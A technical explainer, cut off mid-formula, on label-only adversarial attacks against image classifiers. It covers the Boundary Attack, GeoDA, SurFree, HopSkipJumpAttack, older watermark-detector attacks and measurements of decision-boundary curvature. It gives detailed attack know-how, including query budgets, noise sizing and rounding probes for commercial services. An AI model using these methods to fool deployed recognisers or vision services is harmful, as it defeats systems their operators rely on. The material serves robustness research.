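# Decision-based black-box attacks: how GeoDA, SurFree and related methods find a classifier's decision boundary from labels alone

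## What an attacker learns from labels alone

A decision-based attack, or hard-label attack, makes a machine-learning classifier mislabel an input by changing the input slightly, when the attacker sees only the labels the classifier returns. The attacker submits an image, reads the label, alters the image and submits it again. Most of the research concerns image classifiers built from deep neural networks, but the method works on any system that returns a category, including a face recogniser that only accepts or refuses.

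### Images, boundaries and small changes

For these attacks an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Call that count D. The picture is then one point in a space of D dimensions. A classifier f computes a score for every class at the point x, and its answer, the top-1 label, is the class with the highest score:

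cl(x) = argmax over k of f_k(x)

Since every point gets a label, the labels divide the space into regions. The surface where the label changes is the decision boundary.

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong because of a small, deliberate change, though a person still recognises it correctly. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognises a tiger cat but reports a bus after a slight change to the pixels. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) dates the first demonstration on convolutional networks (the standard image classifiers of the time) to 2013, and notes that others trace the subject to the evasion of spam filters in 2004.

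There are two common ways to measure how small a change is. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the change's squared entries, which is the straight-line distance between the two images. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. Shifting all 150,528 values by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, gives an l-infinity norm of 0.004 and an l2 norm of about 1.5, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms. Below, distortion means the l2 norm unless another is named.

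An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, so it succeeds in a much smaller part of the input space.

### What each kind of access reveals

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's architecture and trained weights, and can use them to compute a gradient. The gradient gives the direction and relative amount to change each of the D values to lower the correct class's score fastest. A score-based attacker sees the scores but not the weights. If a tiny change lowers the score for "tiger cat" from 0.81 to 0.80, the attacker knows that the change helped, and can estimate the gradient from many such comparisons.

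A decision-based attacker sees only the label, which might be "tiger cat" both before and after a small change to an image. Almost every small change to an ordinary image leaves the label the same, so almost no query (one input sent, one label back) shows the attacker which direction to change the image in. A label is informative only where the attacker could not have predicted it, which is close to the decision boundary. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, identify keeping the search in a narrow region around the boundary as the main difficulty of this setting.

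An attacker can also get around the problem with a transfer attack, which involves training or borrowing a substitute model, attacking it with white-box methods, and hoping that the result fools the target too. Some recent decision-based attacks use information from such substitutes. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) divides the field into surrogate-assisted methods and surrogate-free methods, which rely only on the target's labels.

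Label-only attacks are worth studying partly because they are realistic. Xu and colleagues point to cloud vision services and biometric recognisers, which often reveal only a final decision. Labels are also hard to falsify without making the service less useful. Brendel and colleagues tested a label-only attack on networks trained with defensive distillation, a method that had seemed to protect networks but only flattened the gradients that attackers were using. A simple gradient attack failed outright on these networks, but the label-only attack still worked. Its median squared distortion per pixel value rose only from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on handwritten digits, and roughly doubled from a very small value on small colour photographs.

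### The problem and the usual loop

Let x₀ be the original image, correctly labelled. The untargeted attacker wants the nearest image with a different label:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖ subject to cl(x) ≠ cl(x₀)

For a targeted attack, the constraint becomes cl(x) = t, where t is the label the attacker wants. The objective is simple, but the attacker has no formula for the constraint and can only test it, one point per query. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) therefore treats an attack as an efficient way to find an approximate solution.

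Most decision-based attacks go about it with the same loop:

1. Find any misclassified input, however far away. For an untargeted attack, heavy random noise usually does. For a targeted one, any image from the target class will do.
2. Search the straight segment between that input and the original for the place where the label changes.
3. Look for a direction from the original in which the boundary lies closer.
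4. Move there, return to the boundary, and repeat until the queries run out.

The second step is a binary search along the segment from the original, at position 0, to the misclassified input, at position 1. Suppose the label changes at 0.3. The first query, at the midpoint 0.5, returns a wrong label, so there is a crossing between 0 and 0.5. The next, at 0.25, returns the right label, which narrows the interval to between 0.25 and 0.5. Queries at 0.375 and then 0.3125 both return wrong labels, which leaves 0.25 to 0.3125. Each query halves the interval, so after ten the crossing is known to within 1/1024 of the segment. If the two images started 40 apart in l2 distance, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.04. The attacker keeps the misclassified end of the interval, which lies almost on the boundary and is called the boundary point.

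A binary search needs few queries, and Maho and colleagues allow it no more than ten. If the segment crosses the boundary several times, the search is guaranteed to find one of the crossings, but not necessarily the nearest. However precise the search is, it only determines how far to go in a direction already chosen. The third step uses the most queries, and the attacks differ mainly in that step.

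### The Boundary Attack

Label-only attacks existed before 2017, but the direct ones worked only on simple classifiers, such as linear ones. A variant that trained a substitute model on queried labels worked on handwritten digits but had not been shown to scale to natural photographs. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues was the first effective label-only attack on deep networks and natural images. It uses no binary search and replaces steps two to four of the loop with a random walk.

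The walk starts from a misclassified image at distance d from the original. Each round goes as follows.

1. Draw a random number for each of the D values from a bell curve, and rescale the resulting vector to a length of δ·d, where δ is a small fraction.
2. Add it to the current image, then project the result onto the sphere of radius d around the original. The image has now moved sideways, and its distance to the original is unchanged.
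3. Query. If the label has gone back to the correct one, discard the move and draw again.
4. If the label is still wrong, move a small fraction ε of the distance straight towards the original and query again. Keep the new point if it is still misclassified.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. A smooth boundary looks flat at close enough range, and if a flat boundary passed through the current point, about half of all random sideways steps would stay on the misclassified side. The attack therefore increases δ when the share of steps that stay misclassified is near 50% or higher, and decreases δ when the share falls well below that. It adjusts ε by a similar rule, and the walk has converged when ε reaches zero.

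The attack worked surprisingly well for such a crude method. On ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photographs, its median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, another gradient attack. Brendel and colleagues also ran it against two commercial models from the company Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrity faces. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the researchers withheld them from the attack. These models were harder to attack. Most of the changes were many times larger than on ImageNet, and some pictures had slightly noticeable noise, but for most samples the original and altered images were hard to tell apart.

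Attacking with labels alone took many queries. The Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million forward passes per image to converge on ResNet-50, while DeepFool needed 7 forward passes and 37 gradient computations.

### Why a random walk is slow

In many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. The cosine of the angle between a random step and the direction from the current point back to the original averages zero. Its typical size is 1/√D, where D is the number of dimensions, because the squares of a unit vector's D components sum to one and, for a random direction, are equal on average. With D = 150,528, the typical cosine is 1/388, which puts the angle within about 0.15 degrees of a right angle.

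A perpendicular step also carries the point outwards. If the step is 1% of the current distance, then even on a favourable draw its component towards the original shortens the distance by only about 0.0026%, while the sideways part lengthens it by 0.005%. This is why the Boundary Attack first returns the point to its previous distance from the original and then moves it inwards as a separate step. But the inward step has to fit into the room that the sideways step has opened between the point and the boundary. A random sideways step opens very little, because it is also nearly perpendicular to the direction that leads straight away from the boundary.

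For a flat boundary one can work out how little. Let d be the current distance and m the shortest possible one. With a sideways direction of ordinary good luck (one standard deviation to the favourable side) and the best choice of step length, a round can shorten d by a fraction of about

((d/m)² − 1) / 2D

When the current image is a hundred times further away than necessary, the gain is 3% per lucky round. At ten times it is 0.03%, and at 1.4 times about one part in 300,000. Progress is therefore quick at first and then nearly stops, which agrees with what Brendel and colleagues saw. In one targeted run, which turned a Dalmatian into a tiger cat that the network still labelled as a Dalmatian, about 10,000 queries removed every visible trace of the dog, and the remaining million or so went into closing the remaining distance.

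Xu and colleagues also object that the walk relies almost entirely on fresh random draws and neglects what earlier queries have shown. Later attacks respond to the formula in two ways. Some use queries to estimate the normal vector, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so that they no longer step blindly. Many also reduce D by restricting the search to a subspace, usually the low frequencies of the image, though the closest adversarial example may lie outside it.

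### Distortion, budget and success rate

Maho and colleagues define two measures for comparing such attacks. The first is distortion as a function of queries. For one image, d(k) is the smallest distortion among those of the first k queries that the classifier mislabeled, and the reported figure is the mean of d(k) over a set of test images. The second is the success rate S(d_t, K), the share of test images for which the attack gets below a target distortion d_t within K queries. If the target is 10, an attack whose best misclassified image is at distance 12 has failed.

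Which attack produces the least distortion depends on the query budget. In untargeted tests by Xu and colleagues on the network Inception-v4, SurFree had a mean distortion of 38.5 after 2,000 queries, against 44.5 for HopSkipJumpAttack, which estimates the normal vector. Both averaged 26.3 at 4,000 queries, and by 10,000 HopSkipJumpAttack had the lower mean, 11.7 against 13.8. In targeted attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack's mean distortion at 10,000 queries was 33.0, nearly three times the untargeted figure.

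Absolute numbers from different papers are rarely comparable. Brendel and colleagues report a median squared distortion per pixel value, while most later work reports a mean l2 distance. Success thresholds also differ. Xu and colleagues use the square root of 0.001 times the number of input values, or 16.4 for images of 299 by 299 pixels, while Maho and colleagues use 5, 10 and 30 on smaller images. The starting point also affects the results, so Maho and colleagues gave every attack the same first misclassified image. They also object to plotting distortion against iterations, because this hides the queries an attack uses for estimation without improving the image.

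The SurFree paper estimates that the number of queries needed per ImageNet image fell from around a million for the Boundary Attack to tens of thousands and then, with GeoDA in 2020, to a few thousand. No decision-based paper before SurFree had reported results below one thousand queries.

### The watermark attacks

Much of this had already been worked out for digital watermarking. A digital watermark is an invisible mark in an image, used for instance to prove ownership, and a detector reports whether the mark is present. Suppose an attacker can run the detector but not look inside it, and wants to remove the mark with as little damage to the image as possible. This is a two-class version of the problem above. Work on these "oracle" attacks goes back to 1997. In *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998) analysed how much information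 a public detector reveals, and put it at up to one bit per experiment.

*The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) then described a version that needs only the detector's yes or no. It picks a random direction and uses bisection to find the distance at which the detector stops finding the mark. It then changes the direction slightly in one coordinate, bisects again and notes whether the distance has grown or shrunk. Repeating this for each coordinate builds up a gradient. The attack then takes a step and starts over.

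In *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007) applied the method to three 512-by-512-pixel images from a public contest. A full round on one such image takes 262,144 nudges, each followed by a bisection, and the contest limited daily calls to its detector. So they first recovered the secret key through nine days of exhaustive search, then ran the detector on their own machines. One round removed the mark from all three images, with a typical change of less than half a grey level on a scale of 255.

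Maho and colleagues, whose own attack borrows from the watermarking literature, credit that literature with all the ingredients now in use: binary search to the boundary, gradient estimation at a boundary point, and dimension reduction. They call HopSkipJumpAttack "very similar" to the blind Newton attack on watermark detectors. Classifier researchers seem to have been largely unaware of this work. *Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018) showed that attacking a classifier and attacking a watermark detector are equivalent optimisation problems, and found that the two communities had developed similar attacks and defences in parallel without noticing.

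They also point out that a watermark's designer can choose the shape of its boundary fairly freely, while a classifier's boundary has to fit its training data. Some designers have made the watermark's boundary jagged to frustrate this kind of search. The shape of a classifier's boundary near a real image has to be measured.

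## How flat decision boundaries are around real images

GeoDA and SurFree start from the same simplification. Close to an image, they treat the decision boundary as a hyperplane, which is to a space of D dimensions what a straight line is to a sheet of paper. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, write this as an equation. If x_B is a boundary point and w is the normal vector there, the boundary consists approximately of the points x for which

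wᵀ(x − x_B) = 0

If the boundary is a hyperplane, one point on it and its normal vector w describe it completely. An attacker who knew w could start at the original image and move along w to reach the nearest misclassified image. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) counts SurFree among the attacks that assume a hyperplane, although SurFree never estimates w.

### What a flat boundary implies

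Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the image. Move a distance t in the direction of a unit vector v. Only the part of the movement that runs along w brings the image closer to the boundary, so the crossing comes where t times the cosine w·v equals r:

t = r / (w·v)

Along the normal the cosine is 1 and the crossing is at r. For a random direction the cosine is typically about 1/√D, as with the Boundary Attack's random steps, so the crossing is at a distance of order r√D, or 388r for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. (Half of all random directions point away from the boundary and never meet it.)

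*Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) reports that DeepFool needed r = 0.209 on ResNet-50. At r = 0.2, a random direction crosses the boundary at a distance of about 78. Spread over all the values, that is a typical change of 0.2 per value, or 51 grey levels out of 255, which is visibly heavy noise. An average change of 0.0005 per value along the normal, about an eighth of one grey level and invisible, is enough to reach the boundary.

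A random direction crosses the boundary within ten times the shortest distance only if the cosine of its angle to the shortest path is at least 0.1. That is 39 times the typical size, and the chance of drawing such a direction is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, so an attack can't rely on random draws to find a good direction.

Partial knowledge of the direction w still helps a lot, though. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies an attacker who picks m random directions in the D-dimensional input space and then finds the best combination of them. The part of w inside this random subspace has length about √(m/D), so the attacker reaches the boundary at a distance of about r√(D/m), where r is the shortest distance. If m is 1% of D, that is only ten times r.

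### Two meanings of curvature

Real boundaries bend, and there are two ways to say by how much. GeoDA defines curvature as

κ = 1/R

where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it. The definition comes from the 2016 work of Fawzi and colleagues. At each boundary point they fit the largest ball on either side and keep the smaller of the two. The smallest radius anywhere on the boundary between two classes is R. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, so its curvature is zero, while a spherical boundary of radius 5 has a curvature of 0.2.

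The other way measures curvature in one direction at a time. At a point on the boundary, a plane that contains the normal vector and one direction along the surface cuts the boundary in a curve. The curvature is one over the radius of the circle that best fits this curve at that point. Here it is positive if the boundary curls around the image and negative if it bends away. A boundary in D dimensions has D − 1 such values, called the principal curvatures, and their average is the mean curvature.

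A boundary can have a very low mean curvature and still bend sharply. If 100 of the 150,527 principal curvatures equal 1 and the rest are zero, the mean is 0.0007, yet no ball with a radius above 1 fits on the side towards which the boundary bends. Positive and negative curvatures can also cancel in the mean, as on a saddle. Rahmati and colleagues justify GeoDA's hyperplane by low mean curvature, but their convergence proof uses the ball definition and requires κr to stay below 1. Evidence of low mean curvature therefore does not show that the proof's condition holds.

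Mean curvature is the right measure of flatness for random directions. A random direction meets a flat boundary after a distance of about r√D, nearly all of it parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, a boundary with curvature c in that direction departs from its tangent plane by about ½·c·r²·D, which is small compared with r only if c·r is well below 2/D. The average of c over random directions is the mean curvature, so a few strongly curved directions do not necessarily invalidate the square-root rule. However, an attacker who has begun to find the normal is no longer moving at random and may move along those strongly curved directions.

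Fawzi and colleagues proved that their rule holds for curved boundaries, under the stricter ball definition of curvature, if κr is at most 0.2·m/D divided by a further constant that is close to 1 for large m. For a single random direction (m = 1), the ball's radius would have to be more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. They estimated from two-dimensional cross-sections that real networks meet the condition when m is about a thousandth of D, but acknowledged that such cross-sections do not capture κ itself. Support for the square-root rule in single directions therefore has to come from experiments.

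### What researchers have measured

Experiments by Fawzi and colleagues in 2016 fit the rule closely. They compared the measured distance in random subspaces with the prediction r√(D/m), using 1,000 images per network. When m was a hundredth of D, the ratio of measured to predicted distance averaged 1.04 for VGG-F and VGG-19, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. It averaged 1.05 for the small network LeNet on handwritten digits, and 1.10 for LeNet on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Ratios slightly above 1 could come from a boundary that bends slightly away from the image or from a search that sometimes misses the nearest point.

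The paper tabulates no results for m/D below one hundredth. For a single random direction, it shows one picture of a cauliflower, which VGG-F classified as an artichoke only once the noise was plainly visible. With the best combination of ten random directions, the noise was much fainter. Another demonstration built the change from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with D/m at 228. The altered image looked the same as the original but got a wrong label, which suggests that the rule also holds roughly for some subspaces that are not random.

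None of this shows how the bending is distributed over directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured that on LeNet and a second small network, NiN, both trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 images they went to the nearest boundary point and computed the principal curvatures there. The large majority were close to zero, a few were clearly positive or negative, and the negative side was the heavier one. (For the hyperplane approximation, GeoDA cites a 2018 paper by the same four researchers, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*.)

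The boundary bends strongly in much the same directions from image to image. The researchers collected these directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary also bent strongly along them near images they had not used. They then took the 200 most important directions, out of 3,072 dimensions, and measured how much of an adversarial change lies within them. The part within them had 0.64 of the change's length for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN, compared with 0.25 for random noise. So the boundary is bent in many of the directions that affect the classifier and flat in those that hardly affect it, which is less convenient for an attacker than the reverse would be.

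The newest measurements agree with this picture but suggest the flat region is smaller. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested 100 CIFAR-10 images on two larger convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70. They looked for the smallest change that flips an image's label, then the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to fifty directions. On a normally trained network, a change of length 0.25 cut accuracy from 95% to 2% along the first direction and to 10% along the tenth.

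Paiton and colleagues found fifty adversarial directions, all at right angles to one another, for every CIFAR-10 image. A single hyperplane cannot produce that result, since any direction at right angles to its normal runs parallel to it. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so at most nine pairwise boundaries surround an image's own class. If all nine were flat, an exact search would run out after nine directions. An inexact search could go on somewhat longer, but the distance to the boundary grew slowly across all fifty directions. This suggests that the boundaries curve, though fifty directions are few out of 3,072.

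They also measured curvature directly, in most detail on ResNet-50, using 50 images and ten directions per image. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. Curvature was notably larger in the subspaces spanned by the label-flipping directions than in random subspaces. In normally trained networks, the mean curvature tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bends away from the image on average. Training on adversarial examples made the boundary flatter.

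Paiton and colleagues also dispute how earlier work computed curvature. Every principal curvature of a sphere of radius R equals 1/R, and two older formulas failed to reproduce this. The formula from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) had an average error of 1/(nR) in n dimensions, which is what one extra zero among otherwise correct values would produce. That error hardly matters in 3,072 dimensions. The other formula, which Fawzi and colleagues also printed in 2017, does not scale the gradient to length one, and its average error reached 150,000. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the older results may be right for the cases studied. If the 2017 computation did scale the gradient, its finding that most directions are flat stands, and the contrast between random and label-flipping subspaces in the new data supports it.

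According to *Exponential expressivity*, the curvature of a decision boundary can grow exponentially with the number of layers in a network with random weights. The flatness near real images seems to come from training rather than from depth alone.

All the trained networks in these measurements are convolutional, and the full curvature profiles come from small images because computing every principal curvature at ImageNet size is impractical. The evidence here for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, is indirect. Reza and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on one called ViT. After 1,000 queries, the median distortion was 15.4 for GeoDA, which treats the boundary as a hyperplane, and 26.4 for HopSkipJumpAttack, which does not. On ResNet-50 the figures were 8.4 and 13.4. GeoDA's early lead on the transformer may not be due to flatness, because GeoDA searched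 only low frequencies and HopSkipJumpAttack did not.

### Where the approximation breaks down

Whether a boundary counts as flat depends on its curvature multiplied by the attacker's distance from it, and this product changes during an attack. For a boundary with a radius of curvature of 10, the product is 0.02 at a distance of 0.2, which is flat for practical purposes. At a distance of 40, where an attack may well still be after its first thousand queries, the product is 4. Reza and colleagues also observe that the boundary looks flatter from the original image as the attack closes in.

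They also analyse a parabola, which makes it easy to see what goes wrong at a distance. Put the image at the point (0, 0), let the boundary be y = x²/4 + 1, and let everything above it be misclassified. The nearest misclassified point is then at distance 1. Now suppose the attacker knows the normal vector at the current boundary point exactly, and searches from the image in that direction:

- From the boundary point (1, 1.25), at distance 1.60, the search finds a new one at distance 1.20.
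- From (2, 2), at distance 2.83, it arrives at (−2, 2), which is just as far away.
- From (3, 3.25), the line misses the misclassified region altogether.

More queries would not help in the last two cases, because the estimate of the normal is already perfect and a hyperplane is the wrong model of the boundary at that range.

The approximation also fails where the boundaries of two classes meet. The 2016 cross-sections show nearly straight lines with sharp corners there, and even a linear classifier has such corners. Over longer distances, a class region is not bounded by a single plane. On the ImageNet network CaffeNet, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) found that a random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually lost it.

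Targeted attacks are the hardest case, because the image must reach one particular class region out of ImageNet's 1,000, and that region may be narrow. Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary for five untargeted and five targeted attacks, in the plane through the original image that contains the current boundary point and the estimated normal. The boundary was only slightly curved in the untargeted cases. In the targeted cases it curved strongly around a narrow region, which a search along the normal can miss, as it does on the parabola. They built a separate version of their attack for this situation. Ten plots, each a flat slice through a space of 150,528 dimensions, are weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. It also fits their results on CIFAR-10, where the version for gently curved boundaries slightly overtook the other even in targeted attacks, given enough queries. Reza and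 colleagues reason that the target's region is wider there because only ten classes share the space.

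## Estimating the direction of the boundary from labelled noise

A binary search gives the attacker a boundary point x_B, but not the normal vector w at that point. To estimate w, GeoDA, HopSkipJumpAttack and many later attacks add random noise to x_B and note which noisy copies the classifier mislabels. Each noisy copy, or probe, costs one query. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Draw N noise vectors η₁, …, η_N. Every entry comes from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
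2. Query x_B + η_i for each i.
3. Set y_i to +1 if the classifier mislabels the probe and to −1 if it returns the correct label. In a targeted attack, +1 stands for the target label and −1 for any other.
4. Add up the products y_i·η_i and rescale the sum to length one:

ŵ = Σ y_i η_i / ‖Σ y_i η_i‖

### Why the average points along the normal

Suppose the boundary is flat and passes exactly through x_B. Each noise vector η_i has a component a_i along w and a remainder parallel to the boundary. Only a_i affects the label, and the classifier mislabels the probe when a_i is positive. Multiplying a_i by y_i therefore gives |a_i|, which averages √(2/π)·σ, or about 0.80σ. The remainder is independent of a_i and averages zero, so multiplying it by y_i leaves its average at zero. The average of y_i·η_i is then about 0.80σ·w, which points along the normal.

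Rahmati and colleagues get the same result from a 1965 formula for the mean of a Gaussian cut by a plane. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how strongly the noise varies in each direction. The noise in the mislabelled probes then has the mean

μ = c₁Σw

where c₁ is a positive number, equal to 0.80 for noise of unit variance. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, Σw is a multiple of w. The correctly labelled probes have the opposite mean, so reversing their signs lets the attacker use all N probes.

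None of this requires the classifier to have a gradient. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) tested HopSkipJumpAttack on a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that first turned every pixel of a handwritten digit black or white. In the harder of two settings, the attack reached a median distortion of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000.

### How accurate the estimate is

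With a finite number of probes, the sideways parts do not cancel completely. Set σ to 1. The average then has a component of about 0.80 along w, plus a sideways error in D − 1 dimensions. In each of these the error has a typical size of 1/√N, so its total length is about √(D/N). The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is therefore

cos ≈ 0.80 / √(0.64 + D/N)

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (D = 150,528) and 1,000 probes, the sideways error has length 12.3 and the cosine is 0.065, so the estimate is 86 degrees from the normal. This cosine is still 25 times that of a typical random direction. If the boundary is flat, a search from the original image along the estimate crosses it at about 15 times the shortest distance, compared with 388 times for a typical random direction. A cosine of 0.5 would take about 79,000 probes, and 0.9 about a million.

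GeoDA comes with a bound on the error that holds for any finite number of probes. Let μ̄ be the average before rescaling and μ its true mean. With probability at least 1 − p,

‖μ̄ − μ‖ ≤ √(Tr(R)/N) + √(2·λ_max·log(1/p)/N)

Here R is the covariance matrix of the signed noise, Tr(R) = D − 0.64 is the noise's total variance, and λ_max is its largest variance in any direction. The paper's appendix puts λ_max at no more than 0.36, but that is the variance along w. The variance is 1 in directions perpendicular to w, so λ_max is 1. The error hardly matters because the first term is far larger than the second. With 1,000 probes and p = 0.05, the terms are 12.3 and 0.08.

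The error bound is about 15 times the length of μ, which is 0.80, and it falls below that length only after about 240,000 probes. The bound is more useful for deciding how to divide queries between GeoDA's steps than for guaranteeing the accuracy of any one estimate.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more informative result, the expected cosine for a closely related estimator whose random vectors are all orthogonal to one another. In high dimensions, it is close to √(2N/(πD)), which again gives 0.065 for 1,000 probes.

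Their analysis can also be used to calculate how much the attacker loses by seeing only labels. If an attacker could measure the exact slope along each of N perpendicular directions, the best estimate would be the projection of the true gradient onto those directions, with a typical cosine of √(N/D). Using only the signs of the slopes multiplies this cosine by 0.80, and the attacker needs about 57% more queries to make up the difference. So near the boundary, the number of dimensions is a much bigger obstacle than the lack of scores. Newer attacks such as Bounce and TtBA still estimate the normal, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* criticizes methods of this type for needing large query budgets.

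### How large the noise should be

Suppose the boundary point x_B lies 0.001 inside the misclassified region, measured along the normal. A probe gets the correct label only if its noise reaches more than 0.001 back along the normal. This happens for 2% of probes when σ = 0.0005 and 42% when σ = 0.005. If σ is much smaller than 0.0005, every probe gets the same label and the average contains no information about w.

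Larger noise also moves each probe further sideways. The whole noise vector is about 388σ long, or 1.9 when σ = 0.005, and the boundary has to stay nearly flat over that distance. Rahmati and colleagues sent 1,000 queries around a random boundary point and varied σ. The classifier mislabelled every probe both when σ was too small, because x_B was already on the wrong side of the boundary, and when σ was too large, because the noise alone was enough to fool it. They chose a σ between these extremes, where about half the probes get each label.

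HopSkipJumpAttack sets the noise size by a formula. Its probes all have the same length δ, and Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²D² / (8‖∇S‖²)

S is the wrong class's score minus the right class's score, ∇S is its gradient, and L limits how fast that gradient can change. This covers only the error due to curvature, which more probes cannot remove. To limit that error as D grows, δ must shrink in proportion to 1/D, so Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance from the original image divided by D. (Their appendix has an extra factor of ten.) In tests on CIFAR-10, their choice gave a higher average cosine than noise 10 or 100 times larger or smaller.

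At a distance of 10 from a 224-by-224 original, δ is only 0.00007. The binary search has to be precise enough to match, which takes about 26 halvings, whereas SurFree allows ten. Noise this small also disappears if a service accepts only ordinary 8-bit images, in which the smallest change to a value is 1/255. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) attacked two commercial services that have this restriction. They rounded each probe before sending it and used the rounded change in the average. This corrects the average, but the noise still has to be large enough to survive the rounding.

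### Correcting for unequal label counts

When x_B is slightly off the boundary, one label comes back more often than the other. HopSkipJumpAttack corrects for this by subtracting the average label ȳ from each answer:

Σ (y_i − ȳ)·η_i / (N − 1)

Suppose the classifier mislabels 90 probes out of 100. The average label is 0.8, and subtracting it gives each mislabelled probe a weight of 0.2 and each of the other ten a weight of −1.8. The rarer answers count for more, and the weights add up to zero. For a flat boundary, this correction leaves the component along w almost the same but shrinks the sideways error to 60% of its former length. A 90-to-10 split lowers the cosine to about 44% of its value at an even split without the correction, and to about 73% with it.

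Chen and colleagues prove that the subtraction reduces the variance once the average label differs from zero by an amount of order 1/√N. With 100 probes, this amount is around 0.1, or a split of 55 to 45, so the correction starts to help at about the point where the imbalance is larger than chance alone would typically produce.

### Searching in fewer dimensions

The error depends on D/N, so an attacker can reduce it by drawing noise from fewer dimensions as well as by sending more probes. With 1,000 probes in a subspace of 5,625 dimensions, the formula gives a cosine of 0.32, about five times the full-space value. (Making the noise vectors perpendicular would raise it to 0.34.)

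GeoDA restricts the search to low frequencies. The discrete cosine transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. If b₁, …, b_m are the m coarsest patterns, each scaled to length one, GeoDA draws its noise with the covariance matrix

Σ = (1/m) · Σ_j b_j b_jᵀ

where Σ_j means the sum over j. The mean μ = c₁Σw now points along the part of w that lies inside the subspace, and no number of probes will reveal the rest. Let ρ be the length of the part inside. The cosine with the full normal is then

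cos ≈ 0.80ρ / √(0.64 + m/N)

If ρ is 0.5, the cosine falls from 0.32 to 0.16. The cosine can never exceed ρ, and on a flat boundary the closest misclassified image within the subspace is 1/ρ times as far away as the closest one overall.

With few probes, the restriction multiplies the cosine by about ρ√(D/m). A random subspace gains nothing, because its ρ is typically √(m/D). Low frequencies work better because neighbouring values in an image's gradient tend to be similar, so more of the gradient's length lies in coarse patterns. Li and colleagues report that ρ can reach 0.5 when m is a sixteenth of D, where a random subspace would give 0.25. This doubles the cosine, an improvement that would otherwise take four times as many queries. With 100 probes, the cosine rises from 0.02 to 0.04. (The paper says 0.06, which is more than its own formula allows.)

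In GeoDA's results on ResNet-50, the advantage of low-frequency noise shrank as the number of queries grew. After 1,000 queries, the median distortion was 8.16 with low-frequency noise, 31% lower than the 11.76 with noise in all dimensions. After 20,000 queries, the figures were 1.01 and 1.06, a difference of only 5%, as one would expect if the part of w outside the subspace matters more once the estimate inside it is good.

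Li and colleagues compared three subspaces of 9,408 dimensions each. The first consisted of 56-by-56 noise images enlarged to full size by interpolation, and the second consisted of low-frequency patterns. To build the third, they computed gradients for 280,000 images on five substitute networks and kept the directions in which those gradients varied most. The third subspace did no better than the two simpler ones, perhaps because 280,000 examples are too few for a space of 150,528 dimensions. A later attack, PSBA, which *BlackboxBench* (2023) describes, adjusts the scale of the subspace as it runs.

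An autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and decodes them again, can also supply the smaller space. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the noise to the code and runs the same sign-weighted average there. Because decoding loses fine detail, the attack decodes both the original and the altered code and adds the difference between the two results to the original image, rather than submitting the decoded image. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the paper reports distortions six times smaller than those of earlier attacks.

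They also argue that using differences doubles the available dimensions from k, the length of the code, to 2k, but this does not hold for an attack on a single image. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the dimension of the set of differences between any two decoded images, and in such an attack one of the two is always the decoded original. These differences are a shifted copy of the decoder's output, which has at most k dimensions. The improvement more likely comes from keeping the original's fine detail.

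### Borrowing a direction from another model

If the attacker has full access to a different network, they can compute the normal vector there and use it as a hint. Let g be this borrowed direction, scaled to length one. GeoDA includes it by changing the covariance of the noise:

Σ = βI + (1 − β)·ggᵀ

Apart from a constant factor, the mean of the signed noise becomes

μ = βw + (1 − β)(gᵀw)·g

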